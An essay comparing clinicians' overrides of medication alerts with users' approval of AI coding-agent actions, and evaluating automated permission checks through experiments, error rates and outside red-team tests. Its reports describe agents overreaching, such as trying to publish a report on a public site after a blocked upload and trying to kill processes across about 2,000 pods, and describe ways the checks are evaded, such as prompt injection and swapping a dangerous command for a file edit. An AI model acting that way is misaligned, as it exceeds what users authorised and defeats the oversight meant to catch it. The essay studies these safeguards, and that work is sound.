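# What medication-alert overrides teach about human review of AI actions and outputs

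## How medication alerts and AI approval requests compare

A medication alert is a warning that prescribing software shows when an order may be unsafe, for example because two drugs interact or the patient's record lists an allergy. Hospitals and clinics have used these alerts for decades, and prescribers dismiss most of them. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in steps by using tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Many agents stop before a step to show a similar-looking box, called an approval request, that asks a person to allow or refuse the next action or plan. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grant nearly all of these requests.

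Medicine is an obvious place to look for lessons because researchers have counted and argued about dismissed medication alerts for more than twenty years. But with a medication alert, software flags a possible problem in a clinician's plan, whereas with an AI approval request, a person reviews the AI's plan, so the same click can mean quite different things.

### How a medication alert arises

When a clinician orders a drug, decision-support software checks the drug, the dose and the patient's record against a set of rules, which some hospitals write themselves and others buy from a vendor. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviews 69 articles on software that checks for allergies. The basic systems it describes raise an alert whenever the ordered drug, or a drug from a related class, matches an entry on the patient's allergy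 list. More elaborate systems also use context, such as whether the patient has already tolerated the drug.

Many of these alerts are false positives, raised on something harmless. Légat and colleagues attribute this partly to rules that flag whole families of drugs when the chance of a cross-reaction is small, and partly to inaccurate records. In one study they cite, a group of patients with a penicillin intolerance on file had negative skin tests. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had a penicillin allergy re-entered in their records without proper grounds. Every later penicillin order for those 20 patients could set off a false alert.

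A medication alert usually appears as a window over the order screen that describes the problem and lets the prescriber cancel the order, change it, or continue with it. Continuing despite the alert is called an override. Some programs prompt for a reason first. A few alerts are hard stops, which the prescriber cannot dismiss alone.

The best-known figure on overrides comes from van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006). In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, they reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Later counts mostly fall in the upper part of that range. Légat and colleagues report override rates of over 90 percent for allergy alerts that appear during prescribing, although the rate was 81 percent in a three-year count of 158,023 alerts included in their review.

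Alert volume does not obviously explain the override rates. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients, and that clinicians overrode 95 percent of all alerts, inpatient and outpatient. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports only about 8 interaction alerts per 100 orders, of which clinicians overrode 92 percent. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different kinds of alert, but the override rates differed by only three percentage points even though alert volume differed about fortyfold.

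Override rates are sometimes lower. Primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals used a set of interaction alerts that left out many unimportant ones. Clinicians there accepted 40 percent of 24,849 alerts, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, and expert reviewers judged about two-thirds of a sample of the overrides appropriate.

### The overdose of Pablo Garcia

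Hospitals seldom publish a full account of how an error happened. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), published one about a case at his own hospital after interviewing everyone involved, and he returns to it throughout his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The patient, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia, had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections. He entered UCSF's children's hospital on July 26, 2013, for what the book's chapter *The Error* describes as a routine colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, and the hospital meant to keep him on that dose.

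The blog Isegoria quotes at length from Wachter's account of what went wrong. Hospital policy required weight-based orders for children under 40 kilograms, and Garcia weighed 38.6. The resident who admitted him therefore ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 milligrams. A standard double-strength tablet counts as 160 milligrams. A pharmacist had to approve every order, but another policy barred him from approving this one because the computed dose and the tablet differed by more than 5 percent. He texted the resident to ask her to reorder at 160 milligrams, and up to that point everyone had done what the rules required.

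The resident reopened the order, typed 160 and clicked to accept. The unit on the screen was milligrams per kilogram, the default for children of Garcia's weight. She had ordered 160 milligrams for each of his 38.6 kilograms, which is 6,176 milligrams, or 38½ tablets in place of one. (Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, describes the default differently, as the unit last used. On either account the screen supplied the unit and the resident did not choose it.)

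The software caught the mistake and displayed an alert. Wachter, quoted in the eye surgeons' magazine EyeWorld (2017), explains that the resident had a long task list and more sick children waiting, so she took the alert for another annoying one of no clinical significance and clicked out of it. Her experience gave her some reason to dismiss it. In *The Doctor*, his chapter on her, Wachter recounts that even an order of Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child set off an alert. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site PSNet, reports that colleagues had also advised her to ignore the alerts.

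The order went back to the pharmacist, who also got an alert and dismissed it. In Lean Blog's interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter said the pharmacist was working in a cramped room with three other pharmacists while alerts came up on every other medication. The figure 160 in the new order probably also made the alert easier to dismiss, because he and the resident had just agreed on that number.

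A hard stop would have blocked the order, but UCSF had decided against maximum dose limits for an understandable reason. The blog Slackfeed (2015) quotes Wachter as saying that many patients at a teaching hospital have rare diseases or take part in research, so doses far above the published maximum would usually be fine, and that hundreds of hard stops would have led to a stream of angry phone calls to the pharmacy.

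The order went from the pharmacist to a $7 million robot, which packed 38½ tablets. Wachter thinks a technician pouring tablets from a jar, as technicians once did, would probably have stopped halfway and asked what was going on. Nobody checked the robot's output. The writer Nicholas Carr's blog, Rough Type, quotes the pharmacist telling Wachter that the hospital had dropped that check because the machine was so accurate.

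The last person in the chain was a young nurse filling in on an unfamiliar floor. She thought the order was odd, but she knew a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it, and she expected the barcode scanner to flag any error. The scanner only checked the tablets against the order on file, and that order was wrong. After she scanned one tablet, the system called for 38 more. Garcia swallowed them all, half a cupful according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), and hours later he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

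PSNet presents the case as an example of alert fatigue, the loss of response that comes from too many warnings. That fits the resident and the pharmacist, who dismissed correct warnings because they believed the plan was sound. It does not fit the nurse, who doubted the plan and relied on a machine to settle her doubt. Carr calls her mistake automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. The local poison control center had never heard of an antibiotic overdose that large, and a single case this extreme cannot show how common either failure is. It does show that both can occur within one order, a few hours apart.

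### What an approval request asks

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, of which 15 ask users to approve or reject individual operations while the agent works. One example of an operation in the paper is a command to delete all .tmp files in a project directory.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project that has stopped building. After reading some files, the agent proposes a command that deletes .tmp files. The developer sees the text of the command and can allow it this time, allow such commands from now on, or refuse. The command doesn't run until the developer answers. On most projects the deletion would be harmless, because .tmp files are usually leftovers that programs failed to remove. But on this one, a colleague's script might keep the only copy of a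 week's results in such a file, and the text of the command would be the same. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed rules cannot settle such questions, because the answer depends on how the project is laid out and how people work in it.

A medication alert appears because a rule matched a known danger, however loosely. An approval request commonly appears because the action belongs to a certain type, such as writing a file, running a command or contacting an outside service, even if there is no sign of a problem. Wang and colleagues write that one ordinary coding task, such as reorganising a program's login module, can trigger dozens of these requests. They present this as a typical session but give no count of their own, so it is best treated as an informed description. Users can reduce the number of requests by permanently allowing a whole type of action, but this lets the agent do more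 without asking.

Users also have controls other than approval requests. Of the same 21 systems, 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may access, and 14 let them write standing rules.

### Counting hits, misses and interruptions

Evaluating a warning or a reviewer involves four quantities, which are easier to distinguish with an invented example. Clinicians at a hospital enter 1,000 orders, 10 of them harmful, and the software raises 100 alerts.

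| | Alert appears | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful order (10)** | 8 correct alerts | 2 misses by the software |
| **Harmless order (990)** | 92 false positives | 898 orders rightly left alone |

The base rate is the share of all orders or actions that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts or blocks that point to real harm, here 8 in 100, or 8 percent. This value is low even though the software found most of the harmful orders, because there are so many more harmless orders that even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. The false positives are the 92 in the lower left.

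The detection rate is the share of harmful orders or actions that a reviewer stops. It can't be calculated from the table alone because it depends on how clinicians respond to the 100 alerts. A careful group might heed the 8 correct alerts and override the other 92, for an override rate of 92 percent and a detection rate of 80 percent, since they stop 8 of the 10 harmful orders. A careless group might cancel 8 harmless orders and override the other 92 alerts, which would give them the same override rate but a detection rate of zero.

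Approval rates are even less informative. If an agent asks for approval before each of 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, the share of requests that point to real harm is just the base rate, 1 percent, because it asks about every action. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve 99 percent, while someone who approves everything without reading would approve 100 percent. A report that users approve nearly everything is therefore compatible with either kind of review. To distinguish them, one would need to know which actions were harmful from a source other than the log of clicks.

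### Who doubts whom

With those terms in hand, the two tasks line up as follows.

| | Medication alert | Approval request |
|---|---|---|
| **Who proposes** | The clinician | The AI agent |
| **Who objects** | The software, when a rule matches | Nobody yet; any objection has to come from the user |
| **What happens by default** | The order waits; one click sends it on, in a hospital often to a pharmacist and a nurse | The action waits; one click runs it, usually at once |
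| **Who holds the missing information** | Mostly the clinician, who knows things about the patient that the record lacks | Both sides: the user knows what they want and which files matter, while the agent has read material that the user may not have seen |
| **What a miss is** | A harmful order goes ahead, because no rule matched or because the clinician overrode a correct alert | A harmful action runs, because no request appeared or because the user approved it |
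| **What a false positive is** | An alert on a safe order | A refusal of a harmless action; a request about a harmless action costs time but accuses nobody |

The first two rows matter most. A clinician who overrides an alert has already made a plan and keeps to it despite the warning, while a user who approves an agent's action has made no plan for that step and accepts the agent's. If both click "continue" 95 times in 100, the clinician has agreed with the software 5 times and the user has agreed with it 95 times, so identical clicks in a log reflect nearly opposite attitudes to software.

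This limits what we can learn about AI approvals from override rates. Habituation, a weaker response to a stimulus after repeated exposure, would raise both override and approval rates, since continuing is the easier click in both cases. Automation bias would lower override rates but raise approval rates, because clinicians who deferred to their software would heed its alerts, while users who deferred to their agent would approve more of its requests. A hospital where prescribers override nine alerts in ten is therefore poor evidence that people trust machines too much and, if anything, is evidence against it.

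People do sometimes defer to a warning. In passages that Isegoria reproduces, Wachter describes a flight-simulator study by psychologist Kathleen Mosier in which experienced commercial pilots saw a warning light for an engine fire while several other instruments pointed to a false alarm. All 21 pilots who saw the light shut down the working engine, and two-thirds of them later remembered another sign of fire that had not been present. Cockpit designers keep warnings rare, and Wachter says that well under 10 percent of flights produce any alert. Pilots will probably obey even a false warning because they see so few, whereas residents see them all day and will probably dismiss even a true one, though the study did not test that comparison.

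In medicine, the person most like a user facing an approval request is the nurse with the cup of tablets, because she received a finished plan that other people and machines had already endorsed. But she knew roughly what a normal dose looks like, and 38½ tablets are hard to overlook. The user has less to go on, because the .tmp command looks the same whether or not it destroys someone's work.

The tasks also differ in how many human judgments each action gets. A medication alert is a second check on a decision that a trained person has already made, and in a hospital more checks follow. Wachter counts five or six points at which somebody could have caught the Garcia error after the resident made it. All of those checks failed, but on an ordinary day some would have worked. An approval may be the only human judgment that a particular AI action gets. The user chose the task and may have set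 boundaries for it, and a developer with good backups can undo a bad deletion, but no one else looks at the command between the user's approval and its execution.

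## The view that automated checks should replace most approvals

Anthropic thinks most of these human judgments are worth little and that software should make them instead. Its argument begins with the number of requests. A developer working with a coding agent may get dozens or hundreds a day, usually in the middle of something else, and nearly all are for harmless commands. Nobody reads that many carefully for long. People begin to approve them by reflex, and then the requests slow the work down without making it safer, so many users switch them off.

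The proposed remedy is an automated check, a model or rule that allows or blocks an agent's action without asking a person. It handles routine actions, and the user normally hears about one only after repeated blocks. For the argument to work, the check only has to do better than the review users actually provide, which is worse than the review they would provide if they read everything.

Anthropic has acted on this view. In August 2026 it made its automated check, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October it extended the default to most of its apps on those plans. By November auto mode was the starting setting for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

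### What users do with approval requests

In March 2026, users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the rise may come from a different mix of users or commands. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, and users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them.

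The steps users take to avoid approval requests are more telling. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a request. About 5 percent had allowed every command. Another 43 percent had allowed anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with standing rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62 percent of users had turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests off.

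OpenAI has seen the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had set a rule that always let Codex start another copy of itself with its restrictions off.

Prescribers who are tired of medication alerts can usually only click through them faster, but developers can turn off approval requests. For many users, the realistic alternative to an automated check is therefore no check at all. The case for automation is easy to make for these users, but harder to make for those who still read the requests. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

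### How the automated check works

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, asked to tidy up a project that has stopped building, now runs in auto mode. Claude Code first checks each action against a list of safe ones that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, and runs those immediately. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder immediately, because developers normally keep a history of those files and can undo a bad edit. The user's narrow rules still apply, but Claude Code suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script.

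Most other actions, including the command that deletes .tmp files, go to a second AI model, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this check and run. If the model flags the command, it then reasons in writing about what the command would do and whether the user authorized it.

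Anthropic tells the model to read permissions narrowly. In one example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent starts deleting branches from the shared server. The check should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent may also ask the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary approval requests. Users can therefore step in when the check blocks too much, but they offer little protection against actions it wrongly allows, which will usually have run before anyone sees them.

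In March Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the whole process.

| | Fast filter alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look cuts false positives from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more harmful actions through. Designers of medication alerts make the same trade-off when they drop a rule that mostly produces unhelpful alerts.

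The miss rate for real overreach, where an agent does more than the user authorized, is much less certain than the false positive rate. The 17 percent figure comes from nine missed actions out of 52, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic also drew the set from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so it excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which might be harder to catch.

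In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the model took this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The check is thus weakest at judging what the user agreed to, which users can judge best themselves, provided they still read the approval prompts.

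### The experiment with paid testers

To compare the automated check with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Each worked with the agent in an environment built for the study rather than on their own project. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Researchers call this a planted error, a known fault shown to reviewers to measure how often they catch it. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

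The testers refused the planted command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
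| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If people and the check made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16, their usual 13.6 percent. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than one time in a hundred, so the commands that got past the check were probably harder for people too. That inference assumes that the commands differed from one another, but Anthropic doesn't report how many different ones the vendor used. If the vendor reused a few, a single hard-to-catch command could account for many of the 116.

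The overlap weakens the case for a compromise that keeps approval requests alongside the check. The check alone stopped 89.0 percent of the commands. Adding human review, at the testers' level of attention, raised that to 89.6 percent, or 943 commands.

Testers also refused about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits the claim that people cannot sustain attention over hundreds of requests. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random where in the session to plant the command. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 requests may have differed from the others, for example by clicking through quickly from the start.

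Another missing number is how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without it, the 13.6 percent is hard to interpret, because a tester who refused one request in seven at random would have scored about the same. People refuse 3 percent of requests in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then late in a long session, when they refused only 5 percent of dangerous commands, the danger made almost no difference to their answers. The missing number might therefore make the human result look even worse.

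The more serious doubt is that the testers had no data of their own to lose and didn't know the project well enough to tell which files mattered, as its owner would. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. People also defer to agents on tasks that aren't dull. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts followed the agent's randomly assigned preference 86 percent of the time.

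Anthropic commissioned the tester study and sells the product that came out ahead, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, real users would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check. They may well come closer on commands whose danger depends on the project, such as deleting .tmp files, because they know their own projects. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, so that knowledge would have added little.

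### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

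Unlike the paid testers, these users had something at stake. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't establish which mode is safer. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 260 of 10,000 sessions in auto mode, each group would contain about six seriously harmful sessions, and the two modes would be equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates.

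Users also choose their own mode, and some may stick with manual approval because their work is riskier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. If auto mode sessions therefore contain more actions, each session gives the agent more chances to do harm, which makes a lower rate per session stronger evidence in the check's favour. With so much unknown on both sides, the comparison adds only modest support to the experiment.

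### OpenAI's version and outside tests

OpenAI released Auto-review, a similar check for Codex, in April 2026 and gives much the same reasons for it. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project but cannot, for example, reach the internet. Any action outside the sandbox used to need the user's approval, but with Auto-review a separate agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's documentation describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

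Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox and sent the other 720 to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99 percent of requests. Anthropic's users approved 97 percent, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they have stopped reading, while OpenAI presents its own figure as a measure of usability. We can't tell from an approval rate which interpretation is right in either case. The better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer is that it denied 90.3 percent of invented cases of overreach. But Trębacz and colleagues don't compare it with human reviewers, and they warn that people and programs testing it found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

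Anthropic has also let outside firms attack its check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the shared attacks and a set Apollo had withheld.

A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's models with approvals and checks switched off, so the check had almost nothing left to stop. The GPT-5.6 Sol results are better evidence that a check can help, because 19.03 percent of attempts succeeded when that model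 had full access. Anthropic commissioned this test too, and Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents that year, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation from April, found much worse results. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits on what the agent could do were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 percent of those it should have stopped. One cause was that auto mode does not check edits inside the project folder, which made up 37 percent of the actions. Agents could often get the effect of a dangerous command by editing a file instead. Even among the 160 actions that auto mode did check, it missed 70 percent of the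 dangerous ones and blocked 32 percent of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. They also tested an early version, before Anthropic gave the check more information about the project and its surroundings. They had no human reviewers attempt the same tasks, so they cannot say whether people would have done better. Still, ambiguous instructions are common in ordinary work. Auto mode did worst on clean-up tasks, which resemble the .tmp example, missing 93 percent of the dangerous actions.

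### What a wrong block costs

A check that stops more harmful actions may also stop necessary ones. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied this trade-off in a randomized trial, which they ran in 2006 and 2007 and published in 2010. The trial involved trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that Pablo Garcia took under the brand name Septra. Taking it with the blood thinner warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding, so the software warned clinicians who ordered both.

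The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres at random to one of two groups. One group got the usual warning, which HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* describes as a pop-up that was easy to override. The other got something close to a hard stop, since the prescriber could not go on without calling the pharmacy. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 near-hard stops, or 57.2 percent, and after 20 of 148 ordinary alerts, or 13.5 percent. (The resemblance to the testers' 13.6 percent is a coincidence. The clinicians had a warning in front of them, and the testers had none.)

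Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board nevertheless ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine's announcement states that the delays harmed none of the four, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people".

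At the ordinary alert's success rate, 194 alerts would have led clinicians to drop about 26 orders. The near-hard stop led them to drop 111, or 85 more, but it also caused four known delays, one for every 21 additional orders dropped. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 orders would have led to bleeding, which the headline results don't measure. Such delays do not seem typical of alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and it mentions the Philadelphia delays as an exception.

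In most coding work, a wrong block probably does less harm than it did in Philadelphia, where a clinician had to make a phone call while a patient waited. A blocked agent gets the reason at once and can try something else, and Anthropic says a false positive usually means a single retry. At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked about twice. Designers of agents can therefore block on weaker suspicion than hospitals can.

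Anthropic keeps a few rules that work much like the Philadelphia alert. The check should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Retrying after a denial is easy only when the agent has another way to do the task. After three of the seven denials in OpenAI's example, Codex had to stop and ask. An agent that stops at midnight may wait until morning for an answer. When Claude Code runs without a screen for asking anyone, repeated blocks end the job.

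An agent looking for another way to complete a task may also find a worse one. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check caught it, but each further attempt is another chance for the check to miss. If the check misses 11 percent of harmful attempts, as in the tester experiment, and its misses are independent, an agent that tries three harmful versions of the same action will get at least one through about 30 percent of the time.

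### Where Anthropic still wants a person

Anthropic doesn't recommend the automated check for everything. In its August announcement, it still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. *Choose a permission mode*, a page in the product's documentation, suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health-record privacy, still starts with manual approval.

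Some customers set similar limits on automated approval. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each step by hand when working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set the automated check not to approve messages to other people.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the tester experiment. If people catch only one dangerous command in seven, they are poor reviewers for a live database. The advice makes sense if people review much better when they know the system, have something to lose and see few requests. But the testers in the experiment had neither of the first two advantages, and the experiment was not designed to make requests rare.

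Users can switch back to manual approval at any point, but they also have to recognize a high-stakes moment in time, and someone who has stopped watching because of the automated check may not. In one long session inside Anthropic, the check stopped Claude after it tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units into which a computing cluster divides its work, and prepared deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of processors.

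## The view that most overrides are sound and the alerts are at fault

Anthropic takes a 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many people have stopped reading. Researchers in clinical informatics, the study of software and data in medical care, have studied similar numbers for two decades, and many blame the software. If most alerts are irrelevant to the patient, a good doctor will override most of them, and a hospital that wants a lower override rate should fix the rules that trigger them.

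The physician Saul Weingart and his colleagues examined the electronic prescribing records of nearly 2,900 clinicians in three American states. The software had raised almost 230,000 interaction alerts, and the clinicians had overridden about 90 percent of them. O'Reilly (2009), in *Doctors override most e-Rx safety alerts*, quotes Weingart as saying that the systems were "actually torturing" physicians. Weingart thought the doctors overrode so many alerts because too many didn't fit the patient, not because the doctors were reckless.

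Clinicians overrode high-severity alerts almost as often as low-severity ones (89.6 percent versus 92.9 percent). They may not have been reading the alerts, but the software had also put 63 percent of all alerts in its top category, so a "high severity" label carried little information. O'Reilly also reports that Ross Koppel of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts think software makers keep unnecessary alerts because they fear lawsuits over missing ones.

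### What reviewers found in the patients' records

Researchers study whether doctors were right to override alerts by having physicians or pharmacists read the patients' records for a sample of overrides. They call an override appropriate if these reviewers judge that it was right.

Weingart led an early study, *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003), which covered 3,481 consecutive alerts at five practices. Physicians overrode 91.2 percent of allergy alerts and 89.4 percent of high-severity interaction alerts. Reviewers examined 189 cases and judged 36.5 percent of the alerts inappropriate, yet they agreed with the prescriber in 98 percent of the overrides. These figures are compatible because a doctor can be right to override an alert that correctly identifies an interaction, for example when the patient needs both drugs and already tolerates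 them.

Renewals accounted for much of the overriding. The odds that a physician would override an alert were almost 18 times as high for a renewal as for a new prescription, although the sample was so small that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 56. If a patient has taken two drugs together for a year without trouble, that is decent evidence that the combination is safe for that patient. The study recommended that software stop raising alerts in such cases.

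Karen Nanji and colleagues later ran two larger studies. In the outpatient study, published in 2014, they reviewed 600 overrides and found that 53 percent were appropriate. The inpatient study, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017), used three years of alerts from a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians there overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and reviewers judged about 60 percent of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate.

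Results differ greatly between types of alert, which the averages don't show. The table below combines results from both studies. The outpatient figures come from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020). A formulary alert suggests switching to a drug on the institution's preferred list.

| Type of alert | Override rate, outpatients | Appropriate overrides, outpatients | Appropriate overrides, inpatients |
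|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 98% |
| Formulary | 85% | 57% | 83% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 26% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 62% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 2% |

The reviewers judged almost all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts appropriate, but almost none of the overrides of kidney alerts, which recommend a different dose or drug when a patient's kidneys clear the prescribed one slowly. A separate study of kidney alerts, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found only a slightly higher share appropriate, 85 of 289 overrides, or 29 percent. Most of those 85 involved a temporary dip in kidney function.

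The 12 percent figure for outpatient interaction alerts may not be reliable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* found that 68 percent of such overrides were appropriate over the same three years, even though it sampled the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. The two groups of reviewers may have applied different standards, or the review may have copied a figure wrongly. It seems to have made that kind of mistake with Weingart's 2003 study, giving 63.5 percent as the share of overrides that were appropriate, when that appears to be the share of alerts that the reviewers considered valid.

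Reviewers within each study usually agreed with one another. Poly and colleagues report kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But two pharmacists who apply the same checklist will agree even if the checklist is too lenient. Results also vary by hospital. At the two Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often faulted overrides of allergy alerts, the type that looked safest to ignore in the American studies. AHRQ PSNet (2019), in its note on *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, adds that Nanji's inpatient results come from one institution with an older, homegrown system.

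The best support for Weingart's view comes from studies of how many alerts deserved a response. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that one alert in eleven gave a doctor medical grounds to act before the patient's next regular visit. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers judged 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 percent) clinically relevant, although the researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode.

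Even alerts in the top severity category can be mostly unnecessary. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts. Pharmacists who checked some of those overrides recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of them. Nearly half of all the alerts were for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. Other false positives arose because the software looked for interactions over too long a period or ignored test results already in the patient's record.

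### Judgment or habit

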